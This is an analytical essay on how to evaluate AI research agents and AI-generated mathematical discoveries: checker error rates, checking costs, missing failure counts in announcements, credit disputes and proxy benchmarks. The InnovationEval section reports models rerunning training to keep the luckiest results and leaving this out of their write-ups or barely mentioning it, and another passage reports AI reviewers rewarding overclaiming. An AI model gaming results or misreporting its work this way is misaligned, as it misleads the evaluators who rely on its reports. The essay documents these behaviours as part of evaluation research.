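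The team also measured how well reviewers predict conference decisions. An experiment at another leading conference, NeurIPS 2021, had tested human reviewers against each other. Judging by its figures, a human reviewer rejects 52 per cent of the papers that should get in and accepts 17 per cent of the others. The team's automated reviewer rejects only 17 per cent of the papers that should get in but accepts 52 per cent of the others. The two look about equally accurate by overall measures, but in a search for rare hits the human reviewer would miss more of them and the automated reviewer would let through more false ones.

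The table gives the base-rate formula's results for the checkers with published error rates. For the agent journal, a repeated objection counts as a rejection.

| Checker and material | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | a/b | Real share if 1% are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained OSVerify, competition proofs | 95% | 10% | 9.1 | 8% |
| Human reviewers, conference papers | 48% | 17% | 2.8 | 2.8% |
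| Trained OSVerify, research proofs | 95% | 38% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, conference papers | 83% | 52% | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| ResearchArena's manuscript reviewer, conference papers | 76% | 52% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Agent journal's text-only referees, 16 pairs of drafts | 38% | 31% | 1.2 | 1.2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because a proof is either valid or invalid, while a "good" conference paper is one that a committee accepted, and committees make mistakes. Those mistakes make the paper reviewers look worse than they are. Even so, no checker in the table comes near the a/b of 18 in the first example, where 85 per cent of accepted outputs were still false. Measuring these error rates also required someone to establish the right answers afterwards, which may be impossible for some claims about AI safety.

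Using such a reviewer inside an agent is riskier than using it once at the end. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, reports that some systems use an automated reviewer's verdict to decide which of their own papers to keep, and at least one trains on it. The survey cites audits in which AI reviewers overrated papers written by AI, rewarded confident overclaiming and marked down papers for disclosing risks. An agent that selects or trains on such verdicts will tend to produce more papers that overclaim and leave out risks.

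### When checking costs more than generating

Checking costs belong in the value of an agent. If a program screens every output and an expert reads the ones it accepts, the average checking cost in the basic accounting is

C_check = cost of screening + share accepted × cost of one reading

In the first example, the checker accepts 5.85 per cent of outputs. If a reading costs $2,000 and screening is nearly free, C_check is $117 per attempt. Finding one real hit takes about 111 attempts and 6.5 readings, so the readings cost $13,000. At $300 per attempt, as on *FrontierMath Erdős*, running the agent costs $33,000 per hit, more than the readings. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers in First Proof's third round cost $3.60 each. At that price and the same hit rate, running the agent would cost $400 per hit, and the readings would make up 97 per cent of the total.

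Expert review is already the larger cost in First Proof. In the second round, running the four systems cost about $9,100 for 39 submissions. Thirty referees working for two days makes 60 expert-days, or about three and a half for each submission that passed. Checking therefore cost more than generating if a specialist's day is worth more than about $150. For ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose ten answers cost $117 in total, the break-even figure is about $8 a day, assuming those answers took a proportional share of the referees' time.

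Between the two rounds, the price of ten answers from OpenAI's model fell from $117 to $36, and two more of the answers were correct. The third round still needed about thirty specialists for two days. These figures suggest why AI-generated proofs could accumulate faster than people can verify them, as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) predicts.

AI reviews are much cheaper. The agent journal in the November study paid $52.65 for 1,408 of them, about 4 cents each. But they save money only if they reduce how much experts have to read without missing many hits, and the journal's text-only referees could barely tell broken drafts from corrected ones.

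Skipping a check can waste more effort than doing it. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), one mathematician's account of working with an AI system, reports that the system's failures were fluent and plausible. A search that returned nothing because of a rounding fault looked exactly like a search with no solution to find. The mistakes that wasted the most effort were those where the author had put off a check, because later work depended on them.

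An agent can reduce this burden by giving no answer when it is unsure. In its third round, First Proof introduced negative scores for wrong answers to encourage this. If a right answer earns v points and a wrong one loses c, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(v + c). If v and c are equal, that threshold is 50 per cent. For a rare large hit, c should be small compared with v, since a strict penalty would lead an agent to withhold an answer that had a 5 per cent chance of being a great result.

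Including the cost of reading answers can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose one agent has a 3 per cent hit rate and gives a plausible wrong answer the rest of the time. A second agent has a 2 per cent hit rate but gives no answer in 90 per cent of its failures. Each attempt costs $300, a hit is worth $50,000, and an expert reads every answer at $2,000 each. Over 1,000 attempts, the first agent produces 30 hits and 970 wrong answers and loses $800,000. The second produces 20 hits and 98 wrong answers and gains $464,000. The first agent is better only if a hit is worth more than about $176,000.

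## What a record of AI discoveries has to disclose

All of these calculations use the denominator, the number of attempts or problems tried, including failures. Announcements of AI discoveries often leave it out. An agent that solves 100 of 200 problems and one that solves 100 of 10,000 have equally long lists of solutions, although their success rates are 50 per cent and 1 per cent.

A list of correct solutions proves that the agent can solve some problems of that kind. Comparing two agents' lists can't show which agent is better, even if one list contains a much more famous result, because that result may only reflect a bigger campaign.

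### Reporting bias

Publishing some of the failures helps less than one might expect. If p is the true success rate, and developers report a share s of their successes and a share f of their failures, then

reported success rate = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the true success rate is 2 per cent, and developers report every success but only one failure in 20. The success rate in the public record is then 29 per cent. Leaving out results does not bias this rate if developers report the same share of successes as of failures, but outsiders seldom know either share.

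In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from August 2026, Terence Tao complains that most of the public evidence about AI in mathematics doesn't come from controlled tests. Developers leave out their failures, and they often don't disclose how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how far the problem overlaps with earlier literature. These omissions distort the basic accounting. Leaving out failures inflates p, and leaving out computing makes C_run look too low. Human help is a cost too, since a specialist who spends a week preparing a prompt may cost more than the run. Undisclosed overlap makes H too high if most of the solution was already in print.

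Tao contrasts this evidence with First Proof's second round, in which seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Readers can interpret that result because they also know about the three problems that no system passed.

Sometimes even the list of successes is wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Olson (2025) reports in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had taken the answers from the internet.

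### Two records with denominators

Ivanisvili and Seven's database showed a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent on Erdős problems in January 2026. The Decoder's report on the database also covers GPT-5.2 Pro's solution of problem 281, which Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. Someone who had read only about problem 281 would not know that about 98 or 99 of every 100 recorded attempts failed.

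OpenAI's record is much larger. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had begun training the model only on 28 August. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

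The success rate depends on which results count. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers 63 per cent of the 372 problems fully solved, and another 27 per cent solved in special cases. They also count the results that are on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems, and those they judge to be at the level of a Fields Medal.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
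|---|---|---|
| Any published group of results | 372 | 9% |
| Full solution, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |
| Problem on the list of 500 | 90 | 2% |
| "Fields Medal level" | at least 3 | about 0.1% |

Changing the definition of a success can change the 9 per cent figure by a factor of more than 100, while chance alone, with 4,000 problems, would move it by less than one percentage point in either direction.

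The list of 500 also shows that the rate varied with the type of problem. The model can have tried at most 500 problems from that list, so it got results on at least 18 per cent of those it tried, twice its overall rate. The most famous problems may have been easier for the model, or OpenAI may have spent more on them.

### Why the figures are not a trend

AI systems improved a great deal between January and October, but the rise from 1 or 2 per cent to 9 per cent doesn't measure by how much, because the two figures aren't comparable. The January figure covers Erdős problems and the models then available to the public, while the October figure covers most areas of mathematics and a model that only OpenAI could run. The budgets and the definitions of success also differed.

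The same reasoning would imply, absurdly, that OpenAI's own models had become five times worse. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement by the company gave a success rate of 45 per cent. A change in the mix of problems could explain the whole drop. If an agent solves 45 per cent of one set of problems and 5 per cent of a harder set, its overall rate is 9 per cent when nine tenths of the problems come from the harder set.

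The number of problems also differs from the number of attempts. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI as saying that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but this describes the successful runs and leaves out any failed attempts at the same problems. If the model had tried each problem three times, the 9 per cent would be closer to a pass@3 than to a hit rate per attempt.

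### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI asked some mathematicians to form an external advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. The group asked mathematicians how a company should release a large number of results and received over 600 replies.

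A week before the October release, the group published its recommendations in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The table compares some of them with what OpenAI published.

| AGMAI asked for | OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| The time taken and estimated cost for each result | Estimates of computing, with an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
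| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems posed |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the groups |
| A repository that no AI company controls | A GitHub repository run by OpenAI |

The total of 4,000 problems is the most useful item for an evaluator, because nobody could have calculated any success rate without it. AGMAI asked about failures on problems "of comparable difficulty" and asked developers to explain how they had chosen the problems. A list of all 4,000 problems would be more useful than the total alone, because outsiders could calculate a success rate for one field, or for famous problems only.

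The prompts show how much a person contributed, because a prompt may contain only the problem statement or may suggest the method that turns out to work. With ten prompts, outsiders can check this for fewer than 3 per cent of the 372 groups.

The computing figure is an average over results, so it leaves out failed attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs $100 to $1,000. If the model tried each problem once and a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each published result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 including failures, and each full solution about $1,700 to $17,000. Computing time also varied widely between results. One of the most important results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they could lie, did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that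 it used far more than three hours.

OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice and was exploring repositories hosted by the mathematical community. It did not follow AGMAI's first request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI argued that such tests help it develop tools for scientists. The Association for Human Mathematics took this as a reason to reject the whole release, calling it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026).

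AGMAI's request also matters in practice because outsiders who can run the model can measure its success rate on problems they choose, which makes the developer's records less important. While the model stays private, those records are the only evidence about its failures.

### Corrections after the release

On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on its construction. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had repaired 14 others by 10 October. They consider this normal for research at the frontier of mathematics.

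The withdrawals and repairs affected about 2 per cent of the manuscripts. This is a lower limit on the share with errors, since specialists could not have read all 722 manuscripts in four days. Removing three results would barely change the success rate. The 58 per cent of groups without a complete Lean proof are a larger source of uncertainty. If half of those were wrong, the success rate would fall from 9 per cent to between 6 and 7 per cent.

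The sign error also shows that results in one release can fail together. The model's answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function. A mistake in a paper that others rely on could therefore invalidate several hits at once, possibly including the most valuable ones.

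OpenAI changed its approach for its next release, of three results on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to understand the results. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that OpenAI had already handed the work over to the shepherds. They can find mistakes and missing citations, but they can't supply the denominator, which only the developer knows.

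### Who deserves the credit

A result can be correct and new even if the agent contributed little to it. The main ideas may come from earlier papers or from the person who wrote the prompt. The record therefore needs separate evidence of what the agent contributed, which a formal proof does not provide.

The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 led to a dispute of this kind. OpenAI at first said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two cases where mathematicians disagreed. One result improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very high dimension. Its proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but presents the argument as new. Miller accused the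 company of research misconduct.

The other result shows that some groups, in the algebraic sense, cannot be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way. Its key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but faults the company for leaving them out of its publicity. OpenAI changed its wording, said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and planned small updates to the paper.

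The results still have value despite these complaints. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the work on groups "creative and at the same time elementary". But the complaints affect what an evaluator can conclude about the agent. An agent that combines published ideas well is most likely to succeed where the right ideas have already been published, so its record is weaker evidence of how it would do on problems that need a new idea.

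The unit distance proof raised the same issue. Wood told Scientific American that she and her colleagues recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the model had not credited. She said it would be professional malpractice for a human who knew of those results to leave them out. It is hard to establish whether a model "knew" of a paper. AGMAI avoids this question by recommending that developers search for related ideas and cite them even if the model found them independently.

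Unpublished work is harder to trace. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians, and about whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on discoveries they have not yet published. TNW, a technology news site, stresses that some of the accusations come from one participant's account of private conversations. OpenAI disputes that account, and nobody has independently confirmed it. A complete log of the prompts and files given to the agents could settle part of such a dispute.

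### Whether someone else would have found it

A result can be valuable without being very original. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds modest. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. If he is right, the result would probably not have appeared soon without the model, even though it drew on familiar methods. Conversely, a highly original proof adds little if another team would have published a proof of the same result a month later.

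A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a result brings the same benefit v every year, and future benefits lose value at a rate r per year. The result is then worth v/r in total. Suppose also that others would find it independently at a rate λ per year. The agent deserves credit only for the benefits until then, which are worth v/(r + λ) on average. Therefore

share of the value due to the agent = r / (r + λ)

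With r at 5 per cent, the agent should be credited with 83 per cent of the value if others would take 100 years on average to make the same discovery, half if they would take 20 years, and about 5 per cent if they would take one year.

The right λ depends on what is being evaluated. To judge whether AI research in general is worthwhile, an evaluator should ask how long people would have taken to find the result without AI. For the unit distance problem, that might have been a long time, because nobody had asked the right experts to look for a counterexample. To judge one company's agent, the evaluator should also ask how soon other companies' agents would have found the result. People and AI systems solved 17 of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* in about two months. If rivals kept up that pace, the average wait for a solution would be about seven months, and the evaluator should credit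 a single agent with only about 3 per cent of the value.

No one can observe λ directly, so these shares are rough guesses. Still, they suggest that a developer's list of famous results may greatly overstate what that developer added, especially when several developers are working on the same problems.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

Some questions about credit can be tested by experiment. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a procedure called the Discovery Certification Protocol for results with a numerical score, such as a program or a recipe for a material. It has three stages, which they call gates:

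1. An evaluator scores the result on hidden data and checks that it beats a baseline by a useful margin.
2. Fresh copies of the agent try to match that score. They get the same starting information, tools and budget, and every web page that the original agent saw, but none of its experimental results. Any valid method counts.
3. Pairs of agents continue from the same point in the research. One of each pair gets true experimental results, and the other gets neutral messages that contain no measurements. The difference in success shows how much the experiments helped.

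The second stage tests whether the agent needed its own research to reach the result. If even one fresh copy succeeds, the research wasn't necessary. If no copy succeeds, the earlier calculation for agents with no hits gives an upper bound on each copy's chance of success. With 96 copies and 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.7 per cent, just under the 5 per cent limit that Ning and colleagues chose. The test can still miss a small chance of success, because if each copy had a 1 per cent chance, all 96 would fail 38 per cent of the time.

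Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on two real data sets, one about yacht hulls and one about radar signals. For each, the agent had to complete a table of how well 16 versions of a data-analysis method perform. It started with two of the values, measured eight more and predicted the other six. None of the 96 fresh copies matched its score on either data set, which is not very surprising because they had to guess the eight values that the original agent had measured. When new agents could take measurements, they reached the original score in 9 of 30 runs on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data.

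The third stage was inconclusive for both data sets. Formal certificates would require an independent authority, and the team ran all of these tests itself, so it issued none. In a separate trial on a packing puzzle, a fresh copy found two other ways to reach the target score, which shows that the protocol can reject a claim as well as support one.

The protocol doesn't measure credit in the wider sense. Its copies use the same model, so their failure doesn't show that people or other models would have failed. Ning and colleagues leave scholars to decide who found something first. The protocol also applies only to research in which the agent learns from new observations, not to proofs an agent finds by reasoning alone.

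Reruns are still informative for proofs. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture about nearly bipartite graphs in every run, so anyone with access to the model could have done the same. This suggests that λ was high from the day OpenAI released the model. A full test of 96 copies at $300 each would cost about $29,000, so it makes sense only for results that may be worth far more.

### What a usable record contains

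- Every problem posed, how the developer chose it, and the number of attempts on it. Without these, nobody can explain why OpenAI's success rate was 45 per cent in one announcement and 9 per cent in another.
- A definition of success, fixed in advance, and the outcome for each problem. OpenAI's October rate is 9 per cent or 6 per cent depending on whether partial results count.
- The cost of all attempts, including failures. The average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro covers only the published results.
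- The model, the prompts, and any files or other help it received. OpenAI published prompts for ten results, and a full log might have settled part of the Navier–Stokes dispute.
- A search for earlier work, done before the announcement. Such a search could have caught the ten "unsolved" Erdős problems of October 2025 and the missing credit to Miller's paper.
- How each result was checked, which other results it depends on, and a dated list of corrections. One sign error brought down three manuscripts.

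## Tests that stand in for real discoveries

Even a complete record of an agent's attempts may contain only a few hits, and it can take years to learn what those are worth. Evaluators therefore often use a proxy, which they measure instead of the payoff because it is available sooner or more often. Examples include scores on research exercises and experts' opinions of a proposal.

A proxy is valid if it predicts the payoff and an agent cannot raise the proxy without raising the payoff. For example, the number of papers an agent finishes might predict its payoff until someone rewards the agent for that number. The agent can then finish more papers by making each one worse.

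### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, worked out formal conditions for judging policies such as job training, whose effects take years to appear. They start from older data that contain both short-term results S and the long-term outcome Y, and estimate

h(S) = average of Y among past cases with short-term results S

For research agents, S would be test scores and Y the payoff. The evaluator tests two new agents and calculates

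difference in mean payoff = average h(S) for the first agent − average h(S) for the second

This is correct only if attempts with the same scores have the same mean payoff, whichever agent made them. An agent that can raise its scores without raising its payoff breaks this assumption. The link between scores and payoffs must also be the same for the new agents as for the old ones.

Suppose 4 per cent of past attempts with a high test score were hits, compared with 0.5 per cent of the rest. A new agent gets a high score in 60 per cent of its attempts and an old agent in 20 per cent. The index predicts hit rates of 2.6 per cent for the new agent and 1.2 per cent for the old one. Detecting that difference by counting hits would take about 1,500 attempts per agent, but detecting the difference in test scores takes only about 20. Athey and colleagues also found that short-term results could replace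 a longer wait when they studied a job-training programme in California. They used employment in the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years, and the standard error was 35 per cent smaller than when they used the nine-year data directly.

The prediction can be much too high if the developer trained the new agent on similar tests. If half of the agent's high scores reflect only that training, and those attempts are no better than low-scoring ones, its true hit rate is about 1.6 per cent, but the index would still predict 2.6 per cent.

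The evaluator also needs the older data. If low-scoring attempts produce hits 0.5 per cent of the time, it takes about 4,000 of them to see 20 hits. Collecting that much data may be worthwhile because it can be reused for many later agents, but every big change in how agents work is a reason to doubt that the old link between scores and hits still holds.

### Rediscovering a human invention

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented and the agent has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human-invented method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and had to beat a strong existing method without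 internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop. Any new method counted, so they did not have to reproduce SDPO.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. That fell to 15 per cent after adjusting for its much slower training and excluding gains from outside the task's scope. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve on the baseline.

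Both models' write-ups suggested success. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, picking the best of 10 runs will make the method look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The proxy was therefore valid only because people checked the work and removed the false gains.

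GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out after Epoch AI had built the task and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several experiments failed. Neither model matched the paper's results, and Fable 5 didn't match them either when it was given the paper's text. Carrying out a known idea was still difficult for these agents, as it was in *ResearchGym*.

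### What one target can show

SDPO is known to work, so an agent that fails to match it can't have been set an impossible problem, as it might have been with an open conjecture. But testing an agent on one target shows little about how often it would succeed on others. An agent that could match 30 per cent of such inventions would usually fail on a randomly chosen one, and telling it apart from an agent that could match 60 per cent would take about 40 targets, or 120,000 GPU-hours per agent.

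Epoch AI also chose SDPO after it had already succeeded. If SDPO were the best result from 100 human teams, an agent exactly as good as those teams would beat it in only about one attempt in 101. Nobody knows how many teams tried something similar and failed. The comparison is fairer than these odds suggest, because 3,000 GPU-hours let an agent try many ideas and keep the best.

A score of 15 per cent is more informative than a failure, but it is weak evidence that Sol was close to inventing anything, because Sol borrowed the method it used. The target also won't stay useful for long, because once a model's training data include the SDPO paper, the test measures whether the model can use that paper. Epoch AI then needs a new target to measure invention.

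### Shadow evaluations

An agent tested on the main question of an unpublished paper can't have memorized the paper's answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of test a shadow evaluation. The agent writes its own paper on the question, and the researchers who wrote the unpublished one grade it as they would a conference submission. They have spent months on the question, so they can judge an answer in more depth than an ordinary reviewer with a few hours.

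Kirgis and colleagues used two submissions to NeurIPS 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other about detecting when the data in a table have changed too much for a model to handle reliably. For each research question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and full access to the web. The six days included an extra day that the team granted after the agents submitted drafts and rated their own work below the standard for acceptance.

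The authors gave the personas paper a 2 ("reject") on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other paper a 1 ("strong reject"). One reviewer called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other reviewer objected that the agent had tested a few warning signals inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work.

The agents completed all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical problem without help. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors', but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

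The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both papers deserved rejection, so these rejections don't show that the reviewer can recognise good work. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, it may reject everything.

The authors did find a few minor results interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. Findings like this add to R, the value of ordinary results, even if an attempt produces no hit. The team had surveyed twelve collaborators before they saw any results. Their median estimates were a 60 per cent chance that an agent would find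 something interesting and a 30 per cent chance that it would earn at least a weak acceptance.

Unlike Epoch AI, the team found no significant attempt by the agents to inflate results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative findings instead. This may be because they had no single score to raise by rerunning an experiment.

### Limits of the shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues list the small sample as a limitation. They did five runs, including two pilots and one repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and a different agent program. The repeat showed nearly all the same faults, which makes it less likely that one model or program caused them. But an agent with a 20 per cent chance of producing a good paper would fail on both of two questions 64 per cent of the time.

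The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, so this bias probably does not explain the rejections. It could matter more if an agent found an unusual answer that was better than the reviewers' own.

Members of the team have also argued publicly, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that faster progress on narrow, checkable tasks is unlikely to lead to explosive AI progress. They acknowledge that their views could influence their research, and they want people who disagree with them to join the core team of future evaluations. They published the reviews and most of the logs, which lets others check the judgments.

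A good conference paper is still far less than a rare large hit. Passing a shadow evaluation would show that an agent can do competent open-ended research, which may be a necessary step. It would not show how often the agent would produce something exceptional. The method also takes a lot of expert time. The team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs from these experiments, so testing dozens of papers this way would be a large project.

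### Simulated campaigns

An evaluator can run many more attempts if recorded data replace the laboratory. The six campaigns in *Autonomous Science Bench* use published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. An agent orders a batch of measurements, sees the results and chooses the next batch. Five campaigns return the values the original scientists measured, and the sixth uses a simulation. The agent can measure at most 11 per cent of the candidates.

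A campaign has two tests, called gates, and an agent must pass both. The discovery gate scores the candidates the agent chose to measure. In the search for catalysts that make propylene, 14 of 736 candidates count as hits, and the agent has to find at least seven with 60 measurements. Choosing at random would find about one.

The learning gate scores a predictive model that the agent builds from its results. The model ranks candidates that the agent was never able to measure, and its score is

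NDCG@k = (1/Z) × Σ max(y_i − τ, 0) / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to k

Here y_i is the true quality of the candidate the model ranks in place i, τ is a baseline, and Z scales the result so that a perfect ranking scores 1. Good candidates count for more near the top of the list. If three candidates are 3, 2 and 1 units above the baseline, ranking them from worst to best scores 0.79.

The table shows why one gate isn't enough. Scores are multiples of the passing score, so 1.00 is a pass.

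| Campaign | Strategy | Discovery | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosensors | Choose variants by a simple count of their changes, ignoring the measurements | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Suzuki reactions | Choose reaction conditions using the hidden answers, then fit a basic model | 2.28 | 0.86 |
| Propylene catalysts | Use the search method from the original study | 0.57 | 1.07 |
| Magnetic alloys | Spread measurements evenly over alloys with little iron | 0.54 | 1.13 |

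An agent using the biosensor strategy finds hits but learns nothing that would help in a later search. With the propylene strategy, it learns which candidates are promising but finds too few of them within its budget. An evaluator who wants one large hit should care more about the discovery gate, while the learning gate may better indicate whether the agent could repeat its success.

The best of ten combinations of model and agent program passed both gates in 72 per cent of its 18 trials. On the hardest campaign, agents passed in only 5 of 30 trials. Agents pass often enough that comparing them takes far fewer attempts than it would on open conjectures, although with 18 trials the 95 per cent interval for the best combination's pass rate still runs from about 47 to 90 per cent.

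Hits make up about 2 to 20 per cent of the candidates in these campaigns, which makes them much more common than many real discoveries. An agent also can't find anything outside the set that the original scientists measured or simulated, so the benchmark tests how well it searches a space that someone has already defined. The largest hits could come from choosing a new space to search.

Recorded data also allow shortcuts. In the magnetic-alloy campaign, choosing the compositions closest to one recommended in the literature finds 39 of the best 60. The benchmark's designers therefore made the score depend on finding good alloys in two separate regions. They also checked that strategies that make no measurements fail the learning gate. Such checks help establish the second condition for a valid proxy, but only real laboratory results could establish the first. The team plans a version that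 sends orders to a physical laboratory.

### Signs in an agent's search

If features of an agent's search predicted its final result, an evaluator could judge a run before it ended. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for such features by running six agents three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 steps per run. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same program for editing code, so differences in their results came from how they searched.

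The second version of The AI Scientist, which explores a tree of ideas, improved on the starting method by an average of 0.193, where 1 is the full range of the score. The much simpler *autoresearch*, which keeps a change only if it helps, averaged 0.192. Simple search did better on tasks where small changes often helped, while broader search did better where improvements were rare. An agent that began with simple search and broadened it when progress stopped beat all six agents it was compared with.

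Runs tended to end with better results if they improved early or if they moved far from the original code in a few consistent directions. The number of distinct solutions, the cost and the running time were not significantly associated with the result.

These findings seem to conflict with the experiment by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, in which asking agents for similar ideas lowered their success. But that experiment was about an agent's first few ideas, whereas Zou and colleagues compared the code that agents wrote and report only correlations. An agent might start with varied ideas and then do best by concentrating on one.

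Stopping runs because they don't improve early is risky. The AI Scientist was one of the two slowest agents to make its first improvement, yet it had the highest average at the end. The other slow starter, AIRA, finished at the bottom. An evaluator who dropped both early would have lost the best agent. The risk is probably greater in a search for rare large hits, where long stretches without progress are normal.

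Zou and colleagues also cap each run's score at 1 and count results worse than the baseline as zero. Features that predict the average score on this scale may not predict exceptional discoveries.

### Judging research proposals

An evaluator can test whether a model recognises promising ideas instead of waiting for results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check the scores, the team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

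Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. After discussion, they agreed 49 per cent of the time overall, but 68 per cent of the time in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence. Most of the rise from 53 to 68 per cent therefore came from selecting the confident judgments.

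Baig and colleagues then kept pairs with a large difference in score, including pairs of proposals on different questions. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer on 77 per cent of the 92 remaining pairs. Fable 5 agreed on 48 per cent at its lowest reasoning effort and 60 per cent at its highest. The other models scored within the range expected from guessing.

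Even 60 per cent is only about two standard errors above chance, and Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If 19 models each guessed once on every pair, the top score would be close to 60 per cent on average. Fable 5 may have done more than guess, because its score rose by 12 percentage points with more effort both when it compared two proposals and when it scored one at a time. But both tests used the same pairs, so the same lucky matches could have contributed to both gains.

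Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

A model that scored 77 per cent could usefully replace some of the researchers' feedback, but the score only measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing. Selecting pairs with high agreement also tends to remove unusual ideas that divide experts, some of which may become large hits. The grant scores from the US National Institutes of Health could at least be checked against later citations.

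An evaluator could have a model predict which past papers gained citations fastest, instead of asking researchers for their preferences. This would provide many more examples, but a model may do well because its training data shows which papers became famous, or just by recognising fashionable topics.

### Distance from earlier work

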